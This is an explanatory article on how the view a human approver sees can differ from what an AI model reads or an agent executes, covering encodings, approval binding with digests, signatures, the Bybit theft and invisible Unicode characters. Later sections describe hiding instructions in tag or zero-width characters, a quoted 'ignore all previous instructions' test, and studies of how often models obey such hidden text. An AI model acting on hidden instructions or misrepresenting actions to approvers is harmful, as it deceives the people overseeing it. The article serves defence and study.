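# Matching what a human approver sees to what an AI model reads and does

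## How one piece of content comes to have several versions

People who work with AI models often review material, such as a contract or an email thread, before a model receives it, and allow or refuse the actions that an agent proposes. An agent is a model that acts through tools, together with the software that runs it, and it can send messages, edit files or pay bills. Human approval is a common safeguard. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) cites a survey of 21 production agent systems, 15 of which relied on some form of approval during a run. The Model Context Protocol (2024), a standard for connecting models to tools, recommends that applications show users a tool's inputs before calling it. Its July 2026 revision recommends that a person always be able to deny a call.

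Both jobs depend on the screen showing the same thing that the model reads or the computer does. These can differ even when the person makes no mistake, because software often builds the version on the screen and the version for the machine separately. Three terms distinguish these versions. The displayed view is what the reviewer or approver sees on the screen. The model view is the exact text or image that enters the model's context after all processing. The context is all the material a model receives before it produces its next output. The executed action is what the computer or service actually does after approval.

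Checking works only if the displayed view of the input matches the model view, and the executed action matches the displayed view that the person approved.

### From bytes to a screen, and from bytes to a model

A disk stores the one-line note "Order 1,250 kg of flour for Zoë" as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. An encoding defines which bytes represent which characters. The usual encoding is UTF-8, one of three in the Unicode Standard, which gives each character of the world's writing systems a number. In UTF-8, an unaccented English letter, a digit or a comma takes one byte and the ë takes two, so the note has 31 characters, including spaces, and 32 bytes.

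A character is an abstract unit of writing with no fixed shape. Fonts supply the shapes, called glyphs, that appear on a screen or on paper. Hadley (2023), in *How Unicode® Text Makes it to Your Screen*, notes that a single glyph can stand for several characters and that some characters have no visible glyph, so a text can contain invisible characters that readers don't notice. According to the Unicode Consortium's *General Structure*, a chapter of the standard, two systems that receive the same plain text must make it legible but need not make it look the same. The order of the text on the screen can also differ from the order in which it is stored. Software stores text roughly in the order people type it, but when a line mixes Hebrew or Arabic with English, parts of it run in opposite directions on the screen.

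To prepare the model's input, the software starts from the same bytes. Unless it sends the model a picture of the page, it skips the glyphs and first extracts plain text from the file. A plain text file needs almost no extraction, but a PDF needs a lot. Liu and Ming (2026) explain in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* that the PDF format handles drawing and extraction independently. Drawing places shapes at coordinates on the page, while extraction looks up which letters the codes in the file stand for. This design is useful for search, copying and accessibility, but the PDF standard does not require the two results to agree, and users do not ordinarily see the extracted text next to the page.

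A tokenizer then splits the text into tokens, pieces that are often a word or part of one, and the model handles each as a single whole number. *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (2026) describes byte-pair encoding as the de facto standard way to make tokens. A program starts from small units such as single bytes and repeatedly joins the most frequent pair of neighbours in a large sample of text. The joined pieces become the model's vocabulary. Many tokenizers also split up or rewrite the bytes beforehand, as *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding* (2025) notes, so even this last step can alter the text.

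The model also receives other text along with the note. The harness is the software around a model that feeds it input, asks for approval and carries out its tool calls. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness inserts several items before the user's first message, including a description of what the agent may touch and when it must ask, any instructions from configuration files, and the current folder. OpenAI's server then arranges all this into the prompt, along with the tool definitions and a system message. The user writes only part of the prompt, so rereading their own message checks only that part.

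### From a tool call to an action

Suppose the agent reads the note and sets about placing the order. The model cannot order anything by itself. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains, it only emits a structured request, and other software runs the operation. That request is a tool call: a tool name with arguments, usually in JSON, a text format for data made up of names and values. Here the tool might be `place_order`, with these arguments:

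`{"customer": "Zoë", "item": "flour", "kg": 1250}`

So far nothing has happened outside the harness. If its settings require approval for orders, the harness pauses the run until someone approves or rejects the call, as OpenAI's guide to approvals describes. During the pause it shows an approval prompt, the message that asks a person to allow or refuse a proposed action. OpenAI's sample code builds this message from the call itself by inserting the tool's name and arguments into a fixed question. In other products the agent writes the text (a narrated prompt), so the person approves a description of the call. If the person approves, the harness or a remote service runs the tool and adds the result to the context, and the model continues.

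The pause for approval can be long, and the call is stored as data throughout. OpenAI's sample saves the waiting run to a file, which a different process may load later, and Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* covers approvals that can wait for months. *Loopjacking* (Kumar, 2026), a study of approval failures in released agent products, lists the forms that one operation may pass through: a string on the screen, a stored tool call, a later message that continues the task, a reconstructed action, and the arguments finally sent. The approval is sound only if all these forms specify the same effect.

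### What counts as a match

A displayed view is an arrangement of shapes and a model view is a list of numbers, so the two can never be identical. Liu and Ming give a workable definition of a match for incoming documents. Let *V(D)* be the set of claims that a person can see in document *D*, and *Xₑ(D)* the set of claims in the text that extractor *e* produces. A claim is material if its presence, absence or contradiction changes the result of the task. The extraction is sound if *Xₑ(D)* contains no material claim that is absent from *V(D)* or contradicts it. It is complete if it omits no claim in *V(D)* whose absence would change the result. A match therefore depends on the task. A lost page number doesn't affect a flour order, but it would matter to someone who had asked for a citation.

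For outgoing actions, Kumar requires that the complete operation at the moment of use be materially equivalent to what the person reviewed, and that the decision still hold for the current user, task and scope. Weng (2026) states the requirement in the title *What You Approve Is What Executes* and models it on an older rule for digital signatures, "what you see is what you sign". Weng also asks for trusted rendering, in which code that the agent cannot influence produces the displayed view from the real action, and a trusted path, which is a channel between trusted code and the person that the agent cannot write to or answer on.

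### Four places where the versions part

The flour order can go wrong harmlessly at each of the four places.

| Place | What the person saw | What the model read or the machine ran | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding | "Zoë", three letters | Four characters (Z, o, e and a separate pair of dots), so a search of the customer list finds nobody | Convert the note and the list to the same form before searching |
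| Rendering or extraction | Two rows: flour 1,250 kg, sugar 40 kg | "flour sugar 1,250 kg 40 kg" | Rebuild the reading order from positions on the page |
| Summarising | "Order 1,250 kg of flour for Zoë, but not before Monday" | "Order 1,250 kg of flour for Zoë" | Keep the original text with the summary |
| Change after approval | An order for 1,250 kg | An order for 1,520 kg, because a colleague edited it while it waited | Compare the order with the approved one just before it runs |

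The two spellings of Zoë exist because Unicode can encode many accented letters either as one character or as a plain letter followed by a combining accent. The combining form lengthens the note to 32 characters and 33 bytes. Under the Unicode Consortium's annex on normalization (the conversion of such variants to one form), equivalent spellings should always look the same when software displays them correctly, so a reader can't tell them apart on screen. Unicode also has some different characters that look alike, such as the Latin, Cyrillic and Greek "o".

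Liu and Ming tested a version of the scrambled table. Their page shows six items in a two-column grid, which a person reads row by row as A, B, C, D, E, F. The file stores the whole left column first, so an extractor that follows the file's order returns A, C, E, B, D, F. All six items are visible on the page and present in the extracted text, but items from the same row are no longer next to each other.

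Summarising affects both what the model reads and what the approver sees. Bolin writes that once a conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, and the model continues from that. An approver may read a short description of a large action.

Kumar distinguishes changes made after approval from misrepresentation before it, because a test for one misses the other. Someone who inspects only the approval prompt will pass a system that shows the right command and then runs a different one. If the prompt left out half of the command, a check for later changes won't detect the omission.

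### Accidents and attacks

None of the mismatches in the table needs an attacker. Ordinary programming slips are enough: Cloudflare's sample code for a list of pending approvals contains a placeholder amount of 0, with a comment that the real value would come from elsewhere. A developer who copied it unchanged would show approvers a heading of $0 above a description with the true sum. (The same page advises developers to show users all the arguments.)

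Other accidents happen without any change to the call itself. *Approval Laundering* (2026), a study of coding agents, tested a harmless refactoring task with no hostile input, in which the agent issued exactly the command that the operator had approved. In 45% of 20 runs, the command still had a broader effect because it triggered hooks, which are scripts in the project that start automatically. With so few runs, the 95% interval is about 26% to 66%, so the result establishes that this happens but gives only a rough idea of how often. Circumstances can also change after approval. In an example from *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026), a person approves payment of invoice 4711 and the vendor then ends up on a block list, so the approval no longer fits even though the payment is the same. Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Control for AI Agents*, call this the evaluation-execution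 gap.

Attackers can also create these mismatches deliberately, often for prompt injection. Prompt injection is text in outside material, such as a web page, an email or a retrieved document, that a model treats as an instruction. This can happen because models receive the user's request and the outside text in the same context and do not reliably separate them. If the flour note contained an extra line about switching to another supplier, a model might act on it as though the user had asked.

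Prompt injection and mismatches can occur separately. An injected instruction can be in plain sight, where a careful reader would catch it. The strings that Liu and Ming planted in their test documents created a mismatch but were ordinary claims, not commands. The combination is worse than either alone, because the reviewer cannot see the instruction that the model follows.

### Canonical form and digest

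To catch a change after approval, software needs an exact way to compare the approved call with the one about to run. Comparing the raw text does not work well, because the same data can have many spellings:

`{"kg": 1250.0, "item": "flour"}`

`{"item":"flour","kg":1250}`

A canonical form is one agreed way of writing data, so that equal data always gives equal bytes. *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, by Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, defines one for JSON. A program that follows it removes whitespace between elements, writes every number in one fixed style, sorts each object's properties by name and encodes the result in UTF-8. Both lines above then become the lower one.

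From the canonical bytes the program computes a digest, a short fingerprint that in practice changes whenever the data changes. Kodathala and colleagues use the formula

*h* = SHA-256(JCS(Δ))

where Δ is a record of the tool call with its arguments and surrounding details such as the user and session, and SHA-256 is a standard function whose output is always 256 bits long. The harness can store *h* with the approval and compute it again just before execution. If someone has changed 1250 to 1520 in the meantime, the two values differ and the harness refuses to run the call. This is one way to achieve binding, which means tying an approval to one exact action so that nobody can use it for another.

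The scheme doesn't change the characters inside text values, so the two spellings of Zoë give different digests, and a harmless order could fail the check. It also rounds numbers to the precision that computers commonly use, so two different written amounts can share a digest. In one of the specification's examples, 333333333.33333329 becomes 333333333.3333333. Rundgren and colleagues recommend writing numbers that need more precision as text.

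A larger limit is that a digest covers only the data that went into it. If the prompt described "a small flour order" while the stored call held 1,250 kg, the digest would still match at execution, even though the approver was wrong about the order. Binding connects the stored call to the executed action, but trusted rendering is needed to connect that call to what the screen shows.

### Faithful display and understanding

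Identical bytes can also mean different things to different readers. The comma in "1,250 kg" separates thousands in English and marks the decimal in French, and the Unicode Consortium deliberately uses one character for both. An English-speaking manager would read the note as an order for one and a quarter tonnes, and a French-speaking manager would read it as one and a quarter kilograms. Comparing bytes can't detect this difference. The model also has to choose one reading, and its choice first becomes visible in the tool call, where the number has no comma. An approval prompt built from the call would at least show the approver which amount the model chose.

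A display can be accurate and still not help the person understand what they are approving. Weng's example is a command in base64, which writes arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The screen can show the command exactly as it will run, but hardly anyone could read it. Weng also notes that people who face frequent prompts get used to them. A person may also understand a truthful prompt and approve something harmful anyway, which Kodathala and colleagues say their design cannot prevent.

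There is little evidence about how human approvers respond to what they see. Weng leaves comprehension to future work, Kodathala and colleagues used simulated approvers and language models in place of people, and Kumar scripted the approval decision. These experiments can show whether the right information reached the approver and whether the approved action ran, but not how often a person would have noticed that something was wrong.

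## Digital signatures, bank payments and crypto wallets

Well before AI agents existed, designers of digital signatures, online banking and cryptocurrency wallets had to deal with mismatches between what the screen showed and what the system did.

A digital signature is a number that a program computes by taking a digest of a file's bytes and applying a secret key to it. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly these bytes. The calculation does not use what the screen shows. If a computer displays a contract for €5,000 but passes a contract for €50,000 to the signing program, the program produces a valid signature on the €50,000 contract.

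In 1998, Peter Landrock and Torben Pedersen of the security company Cryptomathic coined the phrase "what you see is what you sign" for the missing property. Cryptomathic's *What is WYSIWYS?* describes it as being able to show that the text on the signer's screen is authentic, and that the signer can sign only if nobody has tampered with the text.

Taken literally, the phrase asks for something impossible. As Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues, in *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*, point out, a signer never sees the bits of a document, only one of their possible representations. They propose a definition that also covers the person who later receives the document:

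*F_S(doc)* ≡ *F_V(doc)*

*doc* is the signed string of bits, *F_S* is everything the signer's software does to display it, and *F_V* is the same for the recipient's software. The sign ≡ stands for equal meaning, so the two displays need not look identical. A faxed order, for example, is blurrier than the original but is still the same order. The equation has to hold for every recipient, on any computer, at any time after signing. It also assumes that the signer's display and the signing device receive the same bits, which the system's design must guarantee separately.

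Ordinary document features, such as a field that fills in today's date, can make what a person sees differ from what they signed. Alsaid and Mitchell, in *Dynamic content attacks on digital signatures*, note that the signature on such a document can remain valid while the visible content changes. One response is to allow only very simple documents. In *Robust WYSIWYS*, Josang and Alfayyadh (2008) describe a method that works directly only for ASCII text, meaning unaccented English letters, digits and common punctuation. Richer formatting would need a specially defined layout language. The ASCII limit is a serious drawback, since most contracts have some layout and names such as Zoë contain non-ASCII characters.

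### Signed PDFs that change after signing

The PDF format allows additions to a signed file, because a contract may need a second signature or a comment. Software appends the additions to the end of the file without changing the earlier bytes. The signature covers a fixed range of those earlier bytes, so it stays valid, and the PDF viewer has to check whether the additions are harmless.

Mainka, Mladenov and Rohlmann (2021), in *Shadow Attacks*, found that 16 of the 29 PDF viewers they tested, including Adobe Acrobat and Foxit Reader, still showed a signature as valid after the visible content had been changed. In their scenario, a dishonest employee prepares a document with hidden content, and an authorised person reviews and signs it. The employee then appends a change that reveals the hidden content and sends the file on. The recipient sees a valid signature on a page that the signer never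 saw. Viewers had already begun to block malformed additions after earlier research, but these additions followed the PDF standard.

In one example, the signers saw a form for a donation to UNICEF, with UNICEF's bank details. After the change, the same signed form showed the attacker's name and account number. Another test replaced a font's description, so the stored digits of an account number appeared on the page as different digits. Anyone who copied the text from that file would still have got the original number.

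Mainka and colleagues reported the flaws to the vendors and helped some of them test repairs, so the figure of 16 applies to the versions of that time. They also published a tool that looks for hidden content before signing and for suspicious changes afterwards. A viewer could instead reject every addition made after signing, but it would also reject legitimate second signatures. The researchers conclude that a viewer has to choose between following the standard and being secure.

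### Dynamic linking in European payments

A payment is easier to display than a contract because few of its details matter. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets rules for strong customer authentication, in which payers identify themselves with at least two of three things: something they know, something they have and something they are. Authentication produces a code that the bank may accept only once.

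For remote electronic payments, the regulation adds a requirement called dynamic linking. The payer must be aware of the amount and the payee, the code must be specific to both, and any change to either must invalidate the code. The bank must also protect the integrity of the information on the payer's screen throughout the process.

The regulation leaves the method open, and the European Banking Authority has confirmed that the payer's own device need not compute the code. One possible method is

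*c* = MAC_*K*(amount, payee, *n*)

where *K* is a secret key, *n* is a number used only once, and MAC is a message authentication code, a kind of digest that only someone with the key can compute. Suppose that the manager of a bakery owes a flour mill €940.

1. The manager enters the amount and the mill's account number on a laptop, which sends them to the bank.
2. The bank sends both details to the manager's phone, and the banking app displays them.
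3. The manager confirms with a fingerprint. The app computes *c* from the two details and *n* and returns it.
4. The bank computes *c* again from the payment it is about to make. It pays only if the two values match and nobody has used *n* before.

If malicious software on the laptop replaces the account number in step 1, the phone shows the thief's account and the manager has a chance to notice. If someone alters the payment after step 3, the codes differ and the bank refuses it. Submitting the same approval twice also fails. But if the thief sent the bakery a forged invoice with a false account number, every check would pass, because the bank would make exactly the payment the manager saw and approved.

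The protection is weaker when the manager does everything on the phone, because malware there could alter both the payment and the display. For such devices the regulation requires safeguards, including separate secure environments for running the software and mechanisms to ensure that nobody has altered the software or the device.

Dynamic linking also covers only two details. For a batch of payments, the code must be specific to the total and the list of payees, so the rule does not by itself fix how much each payee gets. Banks may skip strong authentication for some payments, such as those to payees on a list the customer set up earlier. Kodathala and colleagues model approval of agent actions on dynamic linking but require the approval to cover the action's complete effect. For an email, that includes the recipients, text and attachments, since any of them can matter.

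### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in virtual assets from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to a North Korean operation that it calls TraderTraitor.

The money was in a cold wallet, which its owner keeps offline for safety. It was also a multi-signature wallet, a program on the Ethereum blockchain that acts only when enough authorised people have signed. According to Curvegrid's *The ByBit Safe{Wallet} Hack* (2025), three of this wallet's six signers had to sign. The signers prepared and reviewed transactions on a web page run by an outside provider, Safe{Wallet}, then signed them with their own keys.

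The attackers targeted the web page. The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* reports that Sygnia, the security firm that investigated for Bybit, found that they had apparently taken over a Safe developer's computer. *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds* (Sikder, 2025) adds that Sygnia found the malicious code in stored browser files, and that the code disappeared from Safe's storage two minutes after the theft. Bybit (2025) stated that neither Sygnia nor a second firm, Verichains, had found signs of a break-in to Bybit's systems.

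Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, reconstructed what the code did. The code did not affect other customers. When Bybit's staff went to sign a routine transfer, it kept a copy of that transfer and sent a different transaction to be signed. It then attached that signature to the copy, which went to the remaining signers for approval.

| Detail | What the web page most likely showed | What the signers signed |
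|---|---|---|
| Destination | Another Bybit wallet | A program written by the attackers |
| Amount | The sum to move | Zero |
| Type of operation | An ordinary call | A "delegatecall" |
| Effect | A transfer between Bybit's own wallets | New code in control of the cold wallet |

A delegatecall lets another program's code change the wallet's stored data. The attackers' program used this to replace the address of the code that controlled the wallet with an address of their choice. They could then empty the wallet without further signatures from Bybit. Curvegrid reports that this took no more than 13 blocks, or under three minutes at Ethereum's usual pace.

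The left column of the table is partly inference. Rivas and colleagues deduce it from the code, and *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, in Communications of the ACM, also says that the signers saw a legitimate transaction. What appeared on the devices that held their keys is less certain. The devices may have displayed the real transaction in a form that the signers could not interpret. When Rivas and colleagues recreated both transactions on common wallets, the two versions differed in a few fields, including the number for the type of operation, but the rest was hard to read and easy to confuse. The attackers had also given their function the same name and format as an ordinary token transfer. Even a signer who noticed the delegatecall might have accepted it, because Bybit had made a legitimate one on 14 January.

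Requiring three signatures protects against one careless or dishonest signer, but only if the signers' mistakes are independent. Suppose each signer has a one in ten chance of missing a false transaction. If they check separately, all three miss it one time in a thousand. If they all rely on the same false page, the chance that all three miss it is close to the chance that a single signer does. Bybit's signers all used the same web page, so the attackers needed to alter only that page.

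Safe's server also seems to have accepted a record whose signature did not match the transaction in it. Rivas and colleagues confirmed that a later version rejects such records. This fix blocks the route the attackers used, but whoever controls the page's code could still falsify what it displays. The researchers' other suggestions include a simpler wallet program that cannot run arbitrary outside code and an internal service that checks each transaction against fixed rules, neither of which depends on a person noticing a discrepancy.

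### Making a transaction readable

Ethereum wallets once commonly asked people to sign a long string of digits and letters, a practice known as blind signing. EIP-712, an Ethereum standard for structured signing, replaces the string with a message made of named fields, such as a destination and an amount. The wallet displays the fields and computes the digest to sign from the same fields:

*h* = keccak256(0x1901 ‖ domainSeparator ‖ hashStruct(message))

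Here keccak256 is Ethereum's usual digest function, ‖ joins bytes end to end, and 0x1901 is a fixed prefix that marks this kind of message. The domain separator is a digest of details such as the application's name, the blockchain and the receiving program, so that a signature for one application does not work in another. The last part is a digest of the fields and their types.

Bybit's wallet already used EIP-712, but a field can contain another encoded instruction. A wallet can show the string in the "data" field, though the standard gives it no way to explain what the string will do. Rivas and colleagues therefore judge EIP-712 insufficient for nested operations.

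ERC-7730, which the hardware wallet maker Ledger proposed in 2024, defines a file that describes a program's functions in words and specifies how to display each argument. With this file, a wallet can show a transfer of the dollar-based token USDC as "Send 500 USDC" along with the recipient, where it might otherwise show a function code, an address and the number 500000000. The wallet can convert the number because the file marks it as a token amount and USDC amounts are in millionths. A file can also mark a field as a nested call, which the wallet then looks up and describes.

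The display is then only as reliable as the file. A careless or dishonest author could mislabel a function or leave out an important field, so wallet makers have to decide whose files to accept. Not every program can have a file, either. The attackers' program in the Bybit case presumably would have had none, so the wallet would have had to warn the signers or fall back on raw data. A clear warning might have kept them from signing.

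According to Rivas and colleagues, typical browser wallets such as MetaMask and Rabby could display EIP-712 fields in March 2025, but only some hardware wallets could do so on their own screens. It is unclear how widely ERC-7730 was used by late 2026. Counting the wallets that support it would not be enough to find out, because a wallet can support the format and still show raw data for every program that nobody has described.

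### The trusted path and the separate display

Readable text does not help if malicious software can alter it before it reaches the screen. A trusted path prevents this and also keeps such software from answering in the person's place. For example, some Windows computers require users to press Ctrl+Alt+Delete before login. Windows itself handles this key combination, so an ordinary program cannot respond to it with a fake login screen.

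Hardware wallets provide a trusted path through their own small screen and buttons. Weng describes how transaction details pass from a protected chip to the screen without going through the computer's software. A fully compromised laptop can still request a bad transaction, but it cannot change how the device displays it or press the button. A separate device without such a display protects only the user's response, not how the request is shown. A passkey, for instance, is a signing key on a user's phone or computer that signs a request without showing it. Kodathala and colleagues note that users therefore see whatever the web page shows them.

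For agents, Weng considers the trusted path weakest in a text terminal on a shared machine, where the agent may be able to write to the same window. It is strongest on a channel outside the agent's environment.

### What changes with AI agents

Weng identifies two reasons why the hardware wallet's solution does not carry over directly to agents.

One difference is that the untrusted party may write the text the approver sees. A hardware wallet assumes that the computer is compromised, and its protected chip supplies the text. In a narrated prompt, the text comes from the agent, which an attacker may control. The Bybit case makes this difference look smaller than Weng suggests, because the attackers there also controlled the page that described the transaction. But they had to break into another company's systems first, whereas an agent that writes its own approval prompts controls the description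 from the start. Weng proposes trusted rendering, in which a separate program called a mediator intercepts the action and shows the agent's own account only as clearly labelled, untrusted text.

The other is that the raw action may be hard to put into words. Weng writes that a wallet's transaction makes sense to a person after light decoding. That may not have been true for Bybit's signers, but a transaction at least has a fixed format that software can look up. An agent's action may reach the mediator as a program launch, a network request or a file change, and its purpose may depend on a script or disguised text. No decoder can explain every such action. When the mediator cannot classify an action, Weng therefore requires it to mark the action as uninspectable or high-risk, so that the approver never sees a reassuring description of it.

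## Invisible and misleading characters in text

The thieves in the Bybit case had to take over a web page to change what the signers saw. Plain text can create a similar mismatch without a break-in, because Unicode includes invisible characters and characters that change the order or appearance of the text around them. Nearly all of these characters have an ordinary use in some language or program.

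### Six kinds of character

| Character | Ordinary use | What a person sees | What the model may receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag characters | Once labelled the language of a text, now spell codes inside some flag emoji | Usually nothing | Whole sentences in invisible letters |
| Zero-width characters | Join or separate letters in scripts such as Persian and Sinhala, combine emoji | Nothing, or a change in the shape of neighbouring letters | Extra tokens |
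| Variation selectors | Choose between forms of the preceding character | Nothing after an ordinary letter | Extra tokens, often four for each selector |
| Direction controls | Order text that mixes Hebrew or Arabic with English | Text in a different order from the stored one | The stored order, with the controls |
| Look-alike letters | Ordinary letters of another alphabet | A familiar word | A different string |
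| Terminal control codes | Move the cursor, delete or colour text in a command window | What remains after the codes take effect | The overwritten text as well |

Tag characters suit hidden messages best, because there is one for every unaccented English letter, digit and common punctuation mark. Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters* gives a harmless example, a pair of square brackets that look empty but contain invisible letters. Cisco's *Understanding and mitigating unicode tag prompt injection* explains that a tokenizer splits each tag character into a tag part and the ordinary letter, so a model can recover the words.

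Tokenizers seldom discard invisible characters. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (Li, Eichler and colleagues, 2026) tested 130 of them on ten tokenizers. One tokenizer ignored six characters, and the other nine kept all 130. *Imperceptible Jailbreaking against Large Language Models* (2025) found that most of the tokenizers it examined turn over 90% of Unicode's 256 variation selectors into four tokens each.

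Look-alike letters are visible, but readers mistake them for other characters. *Unicode Source Code Handling* (Leroy and Davis, 2024) includes a short program that appears to set every number in a table to zero but clears only the diagonal, because two variables that both look like "i" are different letters, one Cyrillic and one Latin.

*What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024) lists the backspace, the simplest terminal control code, among four ways to disguise source code. Suppose a log stores the characters 1, 0, 0, backspace and 5. A terminal typically writes the 5 over the last 0 and shows "105", while a program that reads the log gets all five characters. Many coding agents ask for approval in a terminal, but there seem to be few measurements of how often such codes mislead the people who approve agent actions.

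### Trojan Source

Programmers met this problem before users of language models did. *Trojan Source*, a paper Boucher and Anderson released in November 2021, showed that source code can look harmless to a reviewer and do something else when it runs. Most programming languages reject control characters among the instructions but accept them inside comments (notes that the computer ignores) and quoted text. Control characters that set text direction can still rearrange the rest of the line on the screen from there, so that part of a comment looks like an instruction or an instruction looks like part of a comment.

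In Boucher and Anderson's Python example, a reviewer sees a function that takes money from Alice's account and would expect the balance to fall from 100 to 50. But the computer runs a "return" command that looks to the reviewer like the end of a comment, so the function stops early and the balance stays at 100. Boucher and Anderson built working examples in 12 programming languages.

A language model that reviewed this file would receive the characters in their stored order, as Python does. The model view would match the executed action, and only the displayed view would be wrong. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026), a paper on coding harnesses, similarly warns that an operator who approves a prompt for an administrator command may approve a different command from the one on the screen.

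To find out whether anyone had already used the trick, GitHub searched more than a billion code changes from January to mid-October 2021 for direction controls left unclosed in a comment or string. It found 7,444 changes, corresponding to 2,096 files that still existed. Of these results, 98.8% were false positives, such as badly formed text in right-to-left languages. The rest used similar techniques, but the examples that Boucher and Anderson describe include a security tool's own demonstration and code that someone had deliberately made hard to read, so they are weak evidence of real attacks. The search flagged fewer than one change in 100,000, so warnings based on it would have been rare, but nearly all of them would have been false.

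Boucher and Anderson contacted 19 companies and organisations before publication, and nine committed to a fix. GitHub now shows a warning banner and makes direction controls visible. Bitbucket also shows the controls, and GitLab and the editor Visual Studio Code show both the controls and possible look-alikes. The Rust compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, stops with an error, and the GCC compiler gives a warning. The LLVM project put its check in a separate tool because of concerns about speed. The Java team declined to change the language and said the problem was one for code editors to solve.

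### How often models follow hidden text

In January 2024, Riley Goodside showed that tag characters could carry instructions to a chatbot. According to Embrace The Red's *ASCII Smuggler Tool*, the pasted text looked simple but contained invisible instructions that made ChatGPT create an image. *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini*, by the researcher vict0ni, later described a calendar invitation with the visible title "Meeting". Google's assistant Gemini, which can read a user's calendar, also received the invitation's hidden characters.

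These demonstrations do not show how often models obey. Graves (2026), in *Reverse CAPTCHA*, measured this with 30 trivia questions, each of which contained an invisible instruction to reply with a different, wrong answer. Graves wrote the instruction either in tag characters or in a binary code made of two zero-width characters. The accompanying prompt gave one of four levels of help:

- no hint
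- a statement that certain characters hid an instruction
- the full decoding rules
- the full rules, with a hidden instruction that also told the model to ignore all previous instructions

Each question has nine versions, one for each combination of two codes and four levels plus a control without hidden text, which makes 270 cases. Five models answered them with and without a tool for running Python code, usually three times per case, producing 8,308 outputs. An output counted as compliant only if it contained the hidden answer and not the visible one.

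| Model | Compliance without tools | Compliance with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |

Tools made such a difference because a model could write a short program to turn the characters back into letters. But the table averages over all levels of help. With neither tools nor hints, no model complied more than 1.1% of the time. With tools but no hints, the rates were between 0% and 11%. When the prompt explained how to decode the characters, the most susceptible combinations of model and encoding reached 98–100%.

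The high figures therefore mainly measure whether a model can decode hidden text when the prompt tells it how, as Graves notes, and are weaker evidence of whether it would do so spontaneously. Someone who controls only a web page or an email normally cannot add decoding rules to the system prompt, but an attacker who also writes a tool description might be able to. Even the 11% measured without hints would matter for an agent that runs code and reads many outside documents.

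Models also differed in which code they followed more often. With tools and hints, GPT-5.2 followed 69–70% of the zero-width messages and almost none of the tag messages. Claude Opus 4 followed all of the tag messages and 48–68% of the zero-width ones. A filter that removes only one kind of character would therefore protect some models much better than others.

Graves also reports that telling the model to ignore previous instructions lowered compliance for Opus 4 (from 32.0% to 23.9%) and GPT-5.2 (from 11.8% to 6.1%), but raised it for Sonnet 4 (from 43.7% to 59.6%). The comparison is uneven because prompts with this instruction always included full decoding rules, whereas the rate for prompts without it appears to include some that had no hints. Sonnet 4's rise may therefore come from the hints, and the instruction probably lowered compliance in the other two models by more than these figures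 show.

### Newer models

The near-zero rates without hints do not hold for every model. Aiersilan, Yousefi and Pless (2026), in *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses*, built a tool for teachers that adds invisible text to an assignment, asking the model to remind the student to do their own work and to end its reply with a fixed code. On 5 August 2026, Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash each included the code in all six trials without a decoding hint. With so few trials, the true rate could be as low as about 54%, but that is still far above 1%.

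By contrast, GPT-5.6 Sol did not react to the hidden text, and Aiersilan and colleagues infer that OpenAI removes tag characters before they reach the model. Claude Opus 5 read the hidden text but did not act on it, and began its reply by telling the user what the text asked for. Of these responses, only Claude's would have shown a reviewer that the displayed view was incomplete.

The two studies report different results for older Claude models. Aiersilan and colleagues rate the Claude 4 generation as following the hidden request in every trial, while Graves found almost no compliance from Claude 4 models without tools or hints. Neither figure is a general rate of compliance, and several differences between the studies could explain the gap. Aiersilan and colleagues' hidden request was to add a line to the reply, which a model can do while still completing the visible task, whereas Graves's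 required a wrong answer. Graves also excluded replies that contained both answers, while Aiersilan and colleagues counted the code wherever it appeared. Aiersilan and colleagues tested Claude through its chat product and based their ratings partly on other people's reports.

When Aiersilan and colleagues added a warning to the prompt to ignore instructions inside the pasted text, the code appeared in at most one trial for each of the three models. Merely forbidding extra lines in the reply worked on Gemini 3.6 Flash but failed on Grok 4.5 in five of six trials and on Gemini 3.1 Pro in all six. Asking a model to restate the assignment, then pasting the restatement into a new conversation, removed the hidden request in all 18 trials. However, this replaces the original with a paraphrase, which can introduce new mismatches.

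Li and colleagues tested which characters reach chatbots by asking each chatbot to repeat its input exactly. DeepSeek and Mistral's Le Chat returned all 130 typed characters. ChatGPT returned 32 when they were typed and 33 when they were uploaded in a text file. The Unicode categories from which the researchers drew their list include 97 tag characters. If all 97 were among the 130, the other characters would number 33, so ChatGPT may filter out tag characters and little else. That would fit GPT-5.6 Sol's lack of response, but zero-width characters, which GPT-5.2 could decode, would remain in the model view.

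### Comparing the defences

Software can remove suspicious characters, normalise them, escape them or mark them on the screen. We can compare these methods on a note that contains a hidden sentence in tag characters, a Cyrillic "о" in an English word, and the Persian word for "update". The Persian word needs a zero-width non-joiner to stop two of its letters from joining. Leroy and Davis point out that without it, the word becomes the name Behrooz.

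| Defence | Hidden sentence | Cyrillic "о" | Persian word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove all invisible characters | Disappears | Stays | Becomes "Behrooz" |
| Normalise | Stays | Stays | Stays correct |
| Escape all invisible characters | Becomes a long row of visible codes | Stays | Has a code in the middle |
| Mark them on the screen only | Becomes noticeable to the person, stays in the model view | Needs a separate check | Stays correct, with a small mark |

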